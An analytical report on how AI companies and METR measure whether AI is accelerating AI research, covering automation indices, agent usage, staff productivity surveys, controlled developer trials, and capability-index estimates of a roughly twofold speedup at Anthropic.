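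Raj reported in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and that more than 90% was at AL3 or above. Subtracting the 26% leaves at least 64% at AL3, where a person still directs the work closely. Anthropic found no area of its R&D at AL5. Mint explains that AL5 would require an AI system to identify a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution, all without human involvement. This is slightly stricter than Epoch AI's wording, which allows a little human involvement.

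The rise from under 1% to 26% does not mean that automation increased 26-fold, because the share at AL4 counts only tasks that have reached a threshold. If a lot of the work was just below that threshold in February, a modest improvement in the models would have been enough for much of it to reach it at once. The average level across tasks would probably have risen more gradually.

The result also depends heavily on how well a model can tell AL3 from AL4 by reading messages. Written records may not show the difference, which is between close direction and supervision. An engineer who posts that Claude fixed the data loader may not mention correcting Claude six times. Other engineers may complain about every correction and never report the tasks that went smoothly. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using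 AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. The company wants other developers to calculate the same measure from their own data and third parties to validate it.

The list of tasks may also go out of date. Epoch AI points out that automated research might need new tasks and drop some old ones. For instance, AI systems may not need to write each other memos summarising their findings if they have other ways to communicate. A share of all the work is hard to compare over several years if the work has changed that much.

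Still, the index is more informative than the share of code written by AI. It covers research tasks that produce no code, and it distinguishes a model that writes a function on request from one that works through a whole problem. Anthropic can also re-rate old records if it improves the method, which it could not do with staff's memories of how they worked a year ago.

Along with the index, Anthropic said that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform. It also reported that in one week of July, safety work received about 6% of its computing power for AI R&D, but about 12% of the part that went to AI-driven R&D. Anthropic describes both figures as conservative and notes that safety research can depend more on people's time than on computing power.

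### OpenAI's automated research intern

In 2025 OpenAI set a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met it. OpenAI uses "research intern" to mean a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

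At the start of the year, the company's median researcher made only modest use of coding agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of model output a day, at the prices outside customers pay, and researchers at the 90th percentile were using more than $7,000 worth. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

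OpenAI also added up how long the agents ran. Before June 2026, the total was less than the hours worked by people in the research organisation. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly warns that this shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds as much to the total as one that spends eight hours solving a hard problem.

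OpenAI sorted the agents' tokens, the small units of text that models process, into Epoch AI's six categories of research work. Token use grew in every category between January and August. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January, and technical help and monitoring of training runs have since grown notably. High-level planning remained a tiny part of the agents' output.

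That last result is weaker evidence than it seems. A decision to drop one project and fund another may take a single sentence, while the code for an experiment takes thousands of lines. Agents could therefore do much of the planning, and that work would add little to the token count. Owen's interviews suggested that working hours have the same weakness as a measure.

Researchers are also running more experiments. In August 2026, the number per active experimenter was the highest in records going back to January 2025. It rose along with use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but the company's computing power also grew a lot over the same period, so agents may account for only part of the increase.

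OpenAI's researchers are posting fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions have not moved to another channel run by people. Several teams that held office hours to help with experiments have seen fewer visitors, and one has stopped holding them. The drop in questions is from only one channel, but it is fairly convincing evidence that agents now do some of the support work. Nobody has much reason to inflate or reduce the number of questions, and people with a broken experiment presumably stop asking colleagues only if they can get help elsewhere.

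### How often people had to step in

OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long each would take a person. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. The company's definition of a research intern allows for this, because the intern works under human direction. But the definition also covers tasks of several days, and agents usually needed help with a single day's work.

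The figure also shows that two companies' success rates can measure different things. Anthropic counts a session as a success only if Claude needed no corrections. Many of OpenAI's successes on longer tasks would probably count as failures under that rule.

OpenAI states that success rates "generally increased across several difficulty buckets" from January to July. Naam disagrees in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), reading the results on real research tasks as flat over the same period.

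Both could be right if one refers to the success rate at each difficulty level and the other to the overall rate. Suppose agents attempted 80 short tasks and 20 long ones in January, and succeeded at 80% of the short ones and 40% of the long ones. Their overall success rate was 72%. In July they succeeded at 86% of short tasks and 54% of long ones, but researchers gave them equal numbers of each. Their overall rate fell to 70%, even though they had improved at both. OpenAI does report that researchers are delegating longer and more complex tasks. However, "generally" and "several" are also consistent with no improvement at some difficulty levels. Settling the matter would require the numbers of tasks and successes at each level.

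The results also exclude tasks whose outcome the classifier could not determine. This probably removes a lot of open-ended research, where it may take weeks to find out whether an idea was good. OpenAI's success rates may therefore be biased towards checkable tasks, as benchmarks are, even though the tasks are real.

Usage can also change without any change in what the models can do. On August 7, OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra to more secure research environments because of early evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, the graphics processors allocated to reinforcement learning on models of Astra's class fell by a further 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the drop, so a chart of Astra's use alone would have looked misleadingly like a collapse in research activity.

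### More activity than finished work

Most of these records count activity, such as lines of code, agent hours, tokens and experiments. Research on software developers suggests that activity can grow much faster than finished output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. A July 2026 study by He and co-authors, covering 802 developers, also found that activity rose faster than finished output.

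The number of commits (saved sets of changes) on GitHub, where most of the world's software developers keep their code, has probably grown much faster than the amount of useful software they finish. GitHub recorded about a billion commits in all of 2025. By mid-2026, Anthropic notes, it was recording 275 million a week, which would come to about 14 billion in a year.

Some of the extra work is useful but would not have been anyone's priority. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. Anthropic gives it as an example of work that would not otherwise have happened, so it did not save the company four years of labour. Anthropic also reports that its staff now come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

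The results for software developers may not carry over exactly to AI research. An AI company writes a lot of code it never means to release, and an experiment can be useful even if it fails. The nearest equivalent of a release is probably an improvement that researchers build into one of the company's main models. OpenAI describes such improvements as the goal of much of its research, but its published measurements cover how many experiments people run, not how many lead to an improvement of this kind.

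## What staff report and what controlled experiments find

Records of code and experiments show how much work people did with AI, but not how much the same people would have done without it. AI companies have mostly estimated this by asking their staff. METR has tested it directly by having software developers do some tasks with AI and others without. In 2025, the developers thought AI was speeding them up, but METR's measurements showed it was slowing them down. Since then, many developers have become unwilling to work without AI, and METR no longer considers the method reliable.

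### Anthropic's staff surveys

Several of Anthropic's system cards, the technical reports that accompany its new models, include staff estimates of how much AI increases their own productivity. METR's November 2026 assessment of the company added more recent figures.

| Model | Who answered | Reported productivity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Fewer than 20 heavy users | Median 2x, mean over 3x |
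| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16 staff | Median 2x, mean 2.5x |
| Claude Mythos Preview (March 2026) | 130 employees | Median 4x |
| Claude Mythos 5 (a few months before October 2026) | Staff using the model | About 6x |
| Strongest internal model (October 2026) | Users of the model, in informal polls | About 12x on average |

The March figure comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. The last figure comes from The Indian Express, which adds that it was double what staff had reported with Mythos 5.

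Reported uplift rose sixfold in about a year, but the figures are not directly comparable. Some are medians and others are means, and one high answer can raise the mean of a small group a lot. The 16 answers about Opus 4.6 ranged from 1.3x to 8x. If only one person answered 8x, leaving that person out would lower the mean from 2.5x to about 2.2x. The respondents also changed. People who use the strongest internal model every day are probably the people it helps most, so their average is likely to be higher than the average for all staff.

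It is unclear what the 12x refers to, because news reports describe it differently. The Indian Express describes people who felt about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes people who thought they could work up to 12 times faster. According to Infobae, METR treated the Slack polls of staff as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the company.

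Anthropic also discounts its staff's answers. In June it said the true figure was probably a bit lower than 4x, citing METR's finding that developers overestimate how much AI helps them. In its August risk report, it estimated that its research as a whole had sped up by less than 2x, though Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less confident in this judgment, partly because its most concrete tests were saturating.

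### The survey of 16 people

In its Opus 4.6 survey, Anthropic asked the 16 respondents for productivity estimates and also whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the company's tests of autonomous work, so the survey answers, rather than benchmark results, became the main evidence in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that the model could not automate R&D.

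In its May 2026 *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR examined the survey and concluded that the evidence did not adequately support this part of the report. The lowest answer respondents could choose was "unlikely", defined on the form as a chance below 50%. Fifteen people who each saw a 40% chance, which is a serious risk, would have given the same answer as fifteen who saw a 1% chance.

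Five of the 16 initially chose a higher answer. After contacting them, Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. It explained that the five had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a "no". An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50%, some only after a follow-up, and that one had not answered. METR expected Anthropic to correct this.

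Contacting only the people who gave high answers can also bias the result. If someone had misread the question and chosen "unlikely", nobody would have asked them to reconsider. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic pressed the five respondents hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

The wording may have biased answers in the same direction. The survey's title mentioned ASL-4, a stricter level in Anthropic's safety rules, and its opening line said that staff answers would be one of the main inputs in deciding whether to rule that level out. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered the framing and the small sample minor problems, and was more concerned about the coarse answer options and whether people can answer such questions accurately. Anthropic could have asked more people, because in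 late 2025 it had surveyed 132 of its engineers and conducted 53 interviews, as O'Reilly reports.

So the same 16 people may have overstated how much the model sped them up and understated how close it was to replacing a colleague.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but it based its judgment on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the model having been public for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. For future surveys, METR recommended more respondents, neutral wording, and either an answer option such as "below 1%" or a free choice of percentage.

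METR also asked for evidence that would be more of a leading indicator, such as spending on the inputs to AI R&D, or algorithmic efficiency (how little computing power it takes to reach a given level of performance). Both would come from inside the company, so METR evidently thinks company data can be leading indicators.

### Speed and value

METR surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. It asked about speed and value separately because it suspected that people usually think about speed when asked about their productivity.

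For speed, respondents estimated how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI, and the median answer was 3x. One value question was how many months they would have needed, without AI, to produce work as valuable as last month's. Another was how many copies of themselves, with the same skills but no AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. A third was what fraction of the value they could have produced without AI. The median answers to the value questions ranged from 1.4x to 2x.

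People can report a larger gain in speed than in value because AI changes which tasks they do. METR gives the example of an academic who spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If the other 36 hours are unchanged, the same week's work would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours without AI, so the academic can truthfully report a speed-up of 3.9x. But without AI the academic would never have spent three weeks on a website. If the site is about as useful as a day's ordinary work, the week was worth 44 hours of ordinary work instead of 40, and the gain in value is 1.1x. METR suspects that Anthropic's staff answer in roughly this way, counting tasks they took on only because AI had made them quick.

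Even the value figures are doubtful. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and they may be unusually interested in AI. METR examined seven respondents who claimed a gain of at least 10x on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect the public work of two, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. The claims of two others did not match METR's sense of what agents can do. One respondent seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR thought this was a gain in quantity more than in value. METR had too little information to judge the remaining two.

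METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They know about METR's research on people overestimating AI, which may have made their answers more accurate or too cautious. METR weakly favors the first explanation.

METR also tried to check the answers against how much of their salary people would give up to keep AI tools for a month. The median was 29%. That seems broadly consistent with a large gain, but METR considers it weak evidence because most of the value of an employee's extra work goes to the employer. The salaries were also guesses that a Claude model made for METR from each person's employer and location.

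Respondents also estimated how much the value of their work had changed, giving 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and they forecast 2.5x for March 2027. METR can compare the March 2025 estimate with an experiment it was running at the time.

### The 2025 trial

The experiment was a randomised controlled trial, which assigns people or tasks to groups by chance so that the groups differ only in the treatment. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, in open-source projects they already worked on. For each task, METR chose at random whether the developer could use any AI tools or none. METR paid the developers $150 an hour and compared how long the tasks took with and without AI.

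The developers expected AI to cut the time by 24%. After finishing, with weeks of experience using the tools, they still believed it had cut the time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%, as METR (2026) restated the result. The developers had misjudged the effect by about 40 percentage points.

Respondents to METR's 2026 survey remembered a gain of 1.3x for March 2025. The developers in the trial had expected about the same gain, since a task that takes 24% less time goes about 1.3 times as fast, but METR measured a different effect. METR knew of no other study that had collected both a perceived and a measured effect from the same people, so evidence on the size of the gap depends heavily on the trial's sixteen developers.

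The slowdown occurred among people who knew their projects very well and were using the AI tools available from February to June 2025. Most of them had less than 50 hours' experience with the coding tool they used. Anthropic's staff now have far more practice and far better models, but they may be more inclined to overrate the models because their employer sells them.

The trial doesn't provide a correction factor for later surveys either. A speed-up of 4x, the March 2026 median, means that a task takes 25% of the time it used to. The developers in the trial believed that AI had reduced their time to 80%, when it had increased it to 119%, an error of 39 points. Adding 39 points to 25% gives 64%, or a speed-up of about 1.6x. But the error can also be treated as a ratio, since 119% is about one and a half times 80%. Multiplying 25% by that ratio gives about 37%, or a speed-up of 2.7x. The trial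 doesn't show which calculation is right, or whether the error is still the same size.

### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025. It included 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks across 143 code repositories.

| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
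| Second trial, ten returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both new intervals include zero, so these results alone do not show that AI sped developers up. Based on conversations with participants, METR nevertheless thinks it likely that developers were getting more from AI by early 2026 than a year before. It also thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than it measured. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) goes further, presenting the data as a sign that newer models speed developers up materially. That conclusion depends on accepting METR's account of why the estimates are too low.

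Its account is convincing, at least about the direction of the error. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take the developer 20 hours alone.

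For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take 20 hours by hand. AI reduces eight of them to 18 hours each and the other two to two hours each. This cuts the total from 200 hours to 148, a saving of 26%. If the developer keeps those last two tasks out of the trial, the researchers measure a saving of only 10%.

Other problems arose after METR had assigned the tasks. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If developers gave up mainly on long tasks, the ones they finished without AI would be unusually short, which would make working without AI look faster than it is. Timing also became difficult because developers often started an agent on one task and did something else while they waited. If a developer runs two agents side by side for two hours, each task takes two hours from start to finish but uses only about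 an hour of the developer's time.

These problems get worse as adoption rises. A valid comparison needs people who are willing to do the same work without AI, and the people who benefit most are the first to refuse. As models improve, the trial loses more of the tasks with large gains. A company relying on it could therefore miss an acceleration, because the measured speed-up could stay flat or even fall while the true one grows.

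Eventually the error might go the other way. One participant compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. People who have not written code by hand for months will be out of practice, and their projects may contain a lot of code that nobody on the team has read, so without AI they may be slower than they were before they ever used it. Comparing their speed with and without AI would correctly measure how much output they would lose if they lost access to it, but would exaggerate how much AI had increased their output since, say, 2024.

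METR is considering several other designs. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to work without AI for a while. Assigning each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI would stop developers from choosing which tasks to submit, but even fewer might agree to take part, and the experiment would need more participants to detect an effect of the same size. METR could also give everyone the same tasks, which would prevent that selection but make the trial more like a benchmark, whose tasks may not resemble the job.

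Another method is to follow the same people over time, without a control group. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that individual employees' output rose as they adopted new AI tools. This rules out the explanation that the most productive people adopted the tools first, but people may also adopt a new tool when they have a lot to do, in which case their output might have risen anyway. The study also still measures output, such as the amount of code, rather than its value to the research.

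### From a faster task to a faster research programme

Even a perfect measurement of one person's speed would not show how much faster the company's research is going. For example, a researcher's experiment might need 12 hours of coding, then ten working days of computer time, then 28 hours of analysis and meetings. With AI, she writes the code in three hours. While the experiment runs, she spends the nine hours she saved making charts that would have taken her 36 hours by hand. Her manager thinks the charts add about a tenth to the value of her work.

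| Question | Calculation | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How much faster did you write the experiment's code? | 12 hours / 3 hours | 4x |
| How much longer would everything you did have taken without AI? | 76 hours / 40 hours | 1.9x |
| How much more valuable was your work? | Her manager's estimate | 1.1x |
| How much sooner did the result arrive? | 15 days / 13.9 days | 1.08x |

All four answers are true. If a poll asks only how much more productive AI makes her, she has to choose among them, and the first is the easiest to remember. The last is closest to what matters for the pace of AI progress, but she may not be able to work it out, since it depends on how long the computers take and on who else is waiting for her result.

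The gain in value can also exceed the gain in speed. Questions about speed don't capture the benefit of tasks that a researcher could not have done without AI. And if her code was holding up five colleagues, saving nine hours on it might be worth more to the programme than to her. METR recommends that companies ask managers, or people who study productivity, about the gain in value among their colleagues. These people are closer to decisions about whether spending on AI tools pays off, and METR thinks their answers might be better grounded and less biased.

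People's attention is also limited. By August 2026, according to Wilmers and colleagues, the AI agents that Anthropic staff used interactively ran for six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their week to read everything their agents wrote. Staff have responded by building tools to monitor the agents. This work is useful, but much of it would not exist without the agents, and a survey about speed could count it as a gain.

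Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* roughly estimates that if AI were as useful to Anthropic as having its staff work four times as fast, AI progress would go about 1.75 times as fast. That would be close to the doubling that Anthropic treats as a dramatic acceleration, and it would shorten the post's forecast for fully automated coding from four years to 1.3. But the post rejects the 4x figure and estimates, with low confidence, that Mythos Preview was worth about 1.55x across all research work and 1.75x for engineering alone. It says that well-informed Anthropic employees who have thought about the matter would probably also give a figure closer to 1.5x.

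This is lower than Kwa's estimate of more than two, which depends on the new code being as good and as concise as the old. If much of the new code is like the charts in the example, his figure is too high. Neither estimate is based on measuring what Anthropic's researchers would do without AI.

METR had better access when it assessed Anthropic in the autumn, including internal surveys by team and about 15 interviews. According to thezvi's commentary *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes the assessment at length, METR found this evidence "challenging to interpret" but consistent with AI use having doubled the pace of progress. If an average answer of 12x is consistent with a doubling, it is probably also consistent with a much smaller speedup, so the case for a doubling has to come mainly from other evidence.

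## Whether the models themselves are improving faster

If AI has made a company's research much faster, its models should be improving faster too. Researchers can check this with a capability index, which combines each model's results on many benchmarks into a single score, by seeing whether scores are rising faster than before. They can also check whether the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance is falling faster. Both methods measure results rather than how staff feel about their tools or how many lines of code they merge, but neither shows why the models improved.

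### How a capability index works

Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 37 benchmarks, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (May 2026). Anthropic calculates its own version, the AECI. Online notes by hugobowne, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, describe the AECI as covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic, along with Epoch AI's public data.

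Both indices use item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the students at the same time. A simple version is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here p is a model's expected score on a benchmark, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a determines how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. METR fits the same kind of curve for its time horizons, but it measures difficulty by how long tasks take humans, whereas an index estimates difficulty from the models' scores.

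Suppose a 2024 model scored 50% on an easy benchmark and a 2026 model scored 50% on a hard one, and neither took the other test. A 2025 model took both and scored 88% on the easy one and 12% on the hard one. If a is 1, the formula puts the 2025 model two units above the easy benchmark and two units below the hard one, so the 2026 model is four units above the 2024 model. Overlapping results like these let an index cover several years even though old benchmarks saturate and new ones replace them. The result depends on the models that took both tests. Few results link Anthropic's internal benchmarks to the public ones, so hugobowne warns against comparing AECI scores directly with ECI scores.

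Anthropic checks for acceleration by fitting two straight lines to its scores over time, one before a certain date and one after, and dividing the second slope by the first. Todd reports that Anthropic once scaled its index incorrectly by using the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a reference point, which made its scores too high. The error did not affect the ratio, because shifting or stretching the whole scale does not change the ratio of two slopes.

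A rising slope is trailing evidence of acceleration because it takes time to show up. On METR's chart of Anthropic's models, the recent trend is about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before. After two months at the faster pace, a model would be only about two points above the old trend, and a single model can easily be that far off by chance. After a year, the gap would be 14 points. In May 2026 Todd thought it was too early to tell whether an acceleration had begun, although METR's later analysis put the change in October 2025.

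Fitting two straight lines also cannot show whether the pace has settled at a new level or is still increasing. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tested several shapes, including a single straight line, a line with one bend, separate lines for reasoning models (which work through a problem before answering) and other models, and curves that get steadily steeper. It tested whether the bend was justified using a statistical criterion that penalises complicated shapes. With only a year of data, a bend and a smooth curve may fit about equally well, but the curve implies much faster progress in the following year.

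Index points have no natural meaning, so it helps to convert them into time horizons. Claude Mythos Preview scored far above Anthropic's earlier trend, and Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converted its gain over Opus 4.6 into about 2.9 doublings of METR's 50% time horizon, from 12 hours to 87. Todd used the same kind of correlation and estimated around 40 hours. METR's tasks were too short to show which estimate was closer. If each doubling corresponds to a fixed number of index points, an index rising 1.9 times as fast would mean, for example, that time horizons double about every two months instead of every four.

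### Computing power for a fixed result

If a company needed 1,000 units of computing power to train a model to a certain score last year and needs 250 this year, its training has become four times as efficient. The gain must come from better methods or data, because buying more chips doesn't reduce the computing power needed to reach a given score. Researchers can test a new method in small training runs before using it to train a large model, so an efficiency gain can show up before the model that benefits from it. This is presumably why METR suggested algorithmic efficiency to Anthropic in May as more of a leading indicator. However, a method that works in small runs may help less in large ones.

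This measure also shows how demanding it would be to double the pace. If a company triples its training compute every year and also becomes three times as efficient, its models improve as if its compute had grown ninefold. Assuming, as a simplification, that every ninefold increase adds the same number of points to the index, the company would need an 81-fold increase to gain two years' worth of points in one year. If its training compute still only tripled, its efficiency would have to improve 27-fold instead of threefold.

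uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German version of part of METR's November report, explains why METR would find a marked acceleration surprising. Research has diminishing returns and depends on growing computing power, so speeding up markedly would probably require remarkable growth in some other input. METR saw Anthropic's historical data on efficiency, but Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the estimates of algorithmic progress among the evidence METR could not publish. The public part of METR's case relies mostly on the index.

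### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and published their assessment on November 5. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. According to thezvi, it had access to:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and answers;
- historical data on training efficiency and on how well Anthropic used its chips;
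- figures for training compute in many parts of the process;
- headcount, and records of which staff had contributed to which advances;
- code output, spending on AI agents, and staff surveys by team;
- internal analyses, including forecasts for a future model.

METR interviewed about 15 key staff on a wide range of topics agreed beforehand, but not on the most sensitive ones. Two Anthropic researchers met the team frequently and helped to collect and analyse data. METR believes these two know more than anyone else at the company about how to measure acceleration. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information that it considered too sensitive.

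METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis. Bot Mutiny also reports that METR disclosed a conflict of interest. A team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached any conclusion. METR therefore did not verify the figures Anthropic had published in September for safety research's share.

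### Estimates of the change in pace

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Others, including the philosopher Toby Ord and dprkay (2026), have since interpreted the chart differently. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that produces a podcast on AI risk, describes Ord's argument, and *dprkay's Shortform* redraws the chart in several ways.

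| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | 1.9x (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative analysis choices | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7x |
| Models from all developers | 1.4x |
| Ord, allowing for a one-off jump with Mythos | 1.4x |
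| dprkay, with a jump at Mythos and a new slope after it | 1.63x the slope before Mythos |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2x, with 1.3x or 3x unsurprising |

According to 80,000 Hours, METR tried different statistical methods, changed the set of benchmarks and left out certain models, and almost every version gave a figure of around 2x. The lowest, 1.1x, would mean almost no acceleration.

Estimates of the speed-up rose during the autumn as newer models were included. thezvi notes that Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 put it at 1.5x or more, about six weeks before METR's report. The Haiku 5.5 card then gave 1.7x, and METR got 1.9x by adding models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively.

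Based on the public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at the old rate. The unreleased models make that much harder to argue, because they kept moving away from the old trend. Anyone outside the company who relied on public scores in October would have missed this evidence.

Some of the chart's data points may not be independent. Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as public models, and dprkay infers that each is the same underlying model as its public counterpart. The models in each pair are only 1.6 or 1.7 points apart, which is about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. If dprkay is right, these unreleased models partly repeat information from the public ones, and the estimate depends more on Model 4.

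### A jump with Mythos

Ord argues that Mythos came from a much larger training run, and that a larger run usually brings a one-off jump in ability. The jump would permanently raise the scores of Mythos and its successors, but it would not mean that research had become faster.

Evidence from spring 2026 supports part of this argument. Mythos Preview cost users about five times as much as earlier models, which Todd took as a sign that it was about five times larger. Anthropic calculated that it was 5.8 points above the earlier trend, which had been rising by 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7, a later model from a smaller class, was only about one point above that trend, within the margin of error. If faster research had caused most of the jump, Opus 4.7 should have benefited too.

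AI assistance was also probably too weak at the time to explain Mythos's rapid gains. Todd estimated that the model represented about six months of progress in two months, or three times the normal pace. He cited an estimate that AI was making Anthropic's researchers about 1.6 times as productive, which he thought would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. Anthropic estimated that even a fourfold gain in productivity would make progress less than twice as fast. Todd thought the gains were more plausibly explained by an unusually large increase in training compute, or by chance and catching up with rivals.

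Todd also proposed testing whether the next one or two big releases would be above the trend too. The unreleased models passed a version of this test. dprkay agrees that they rule out a jump alone, and finds that a jump followed by a moderately faster pace fits the data quite well.

If Anthropic's models gained 29 points in the past year, and 5.8 of those came from Mythos's size, the remaining 23 points are about 1.5 times the earlier yearly gain of 15. This rough estimate is well below METR's 1.9x but still a considerable acceleration. Subtracting 5.8 points may be too much, since some of them could come from better research, or too little, if later models were even larger.

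Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replied to Ord that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, and that the test scores were only the part of the analysis Anthropic had not redacted. This is a fair defence of METR, but outsiders still have no way to choose between 1.4x and 1.9x, because they cannot see the evidence METR found more persuasive.

### Catching up with other companies

The estimate fell to 1.4x when METR included models from all developers. METR said the difference could be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its position, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

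80,000 Hours describes the first explanation as Anthropic catching up, and an invented example shows how this could produce both figures. Suppose Anthropic's best model started the year 8 points behind the best model in the industry, whose score had been rising by 15 points a year. If other companies kept that rate and Anthropic finished the year 6 points ahead of them, Anthropic would have gained 8 + 15 + 6 = 29 points, almost twice the usual amount. The best score in the industry would have risen by only 21 points, or 1.4 times the usual amount. Part of Anthropic's gain would have come from closing the gap, perhaps with methods its rivals already had, so Anthropic could not keep improving in the same way once the gap had closed.

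Under the second explanation, the pooled figure is the misleading one. If other companies had trained their models to do well on popular tests, their scores would exaggerate how far ahead the industry was in 2024 and 2025, making the earlier rate look too high and Anthropic's acceleration too small.

Epoch AI's own index suggests a steadier pace across the industry. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best score from any company had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, close to the 15 points a year it had found with data up to December 2025. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the best score rose by 17 points, or about 16 a year. Epoch AI does see an earlier acceleration, which began around the start of 2024.

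This conflicts with METR's result less directly than it seems to, because Epoch AI's index leaves out Anthropic's unreleased models, which provide much of the evidence for a continuing speed-up. The two indices also measure somewhat different skills. Todd's best guess was that Anthropic's version contains more coding and agent tasks, while mathematics has more influence on Epoch AI's top scores. If AI is helping companies improve models' coding skills most, an index with more coding tasks should show the speed-up first.

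The economist Karthik Tadepalli used public data to check whether the comparison with other companies undermined METR's result. According to 80,000 Hours, he expected that it would but ended up convinced by METR.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

Anthropic trains its models with more computing power every year, but this could explain an acceleration in progress only if training compute had started growing faster. If it tripled every year both before and after October 2025, for example, it would support steady progress. METR, which had seen the figures for training compute, was confident that faster compute growth had not caused the acceleration.

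This leaves many other possible causes, including more computing power for experiments. A hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could also have contributed. According to 80,000 Hours' summary, METR thinks these may have started the acceleration but cannot explain why it has lasted. That seems convincing for a hiring spree, but less so for a new training method, which researchers might keep improving for years.

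The published evidence for AI's role comes mainly from the researchers' own accounts. In interviews, several said that AI had greatly sped up their area. One said people found promising directions because they could "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks." Researchers also reported "signs of life" from models working fully autonomously on some parts of training, but models could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts on their own.

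80,000 Hours also argues from timing, since the slope changed in October 2025, at about the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. This is weak evidence, because METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025. Also, a model trained by October could not have benefited from tools its developers received that month.

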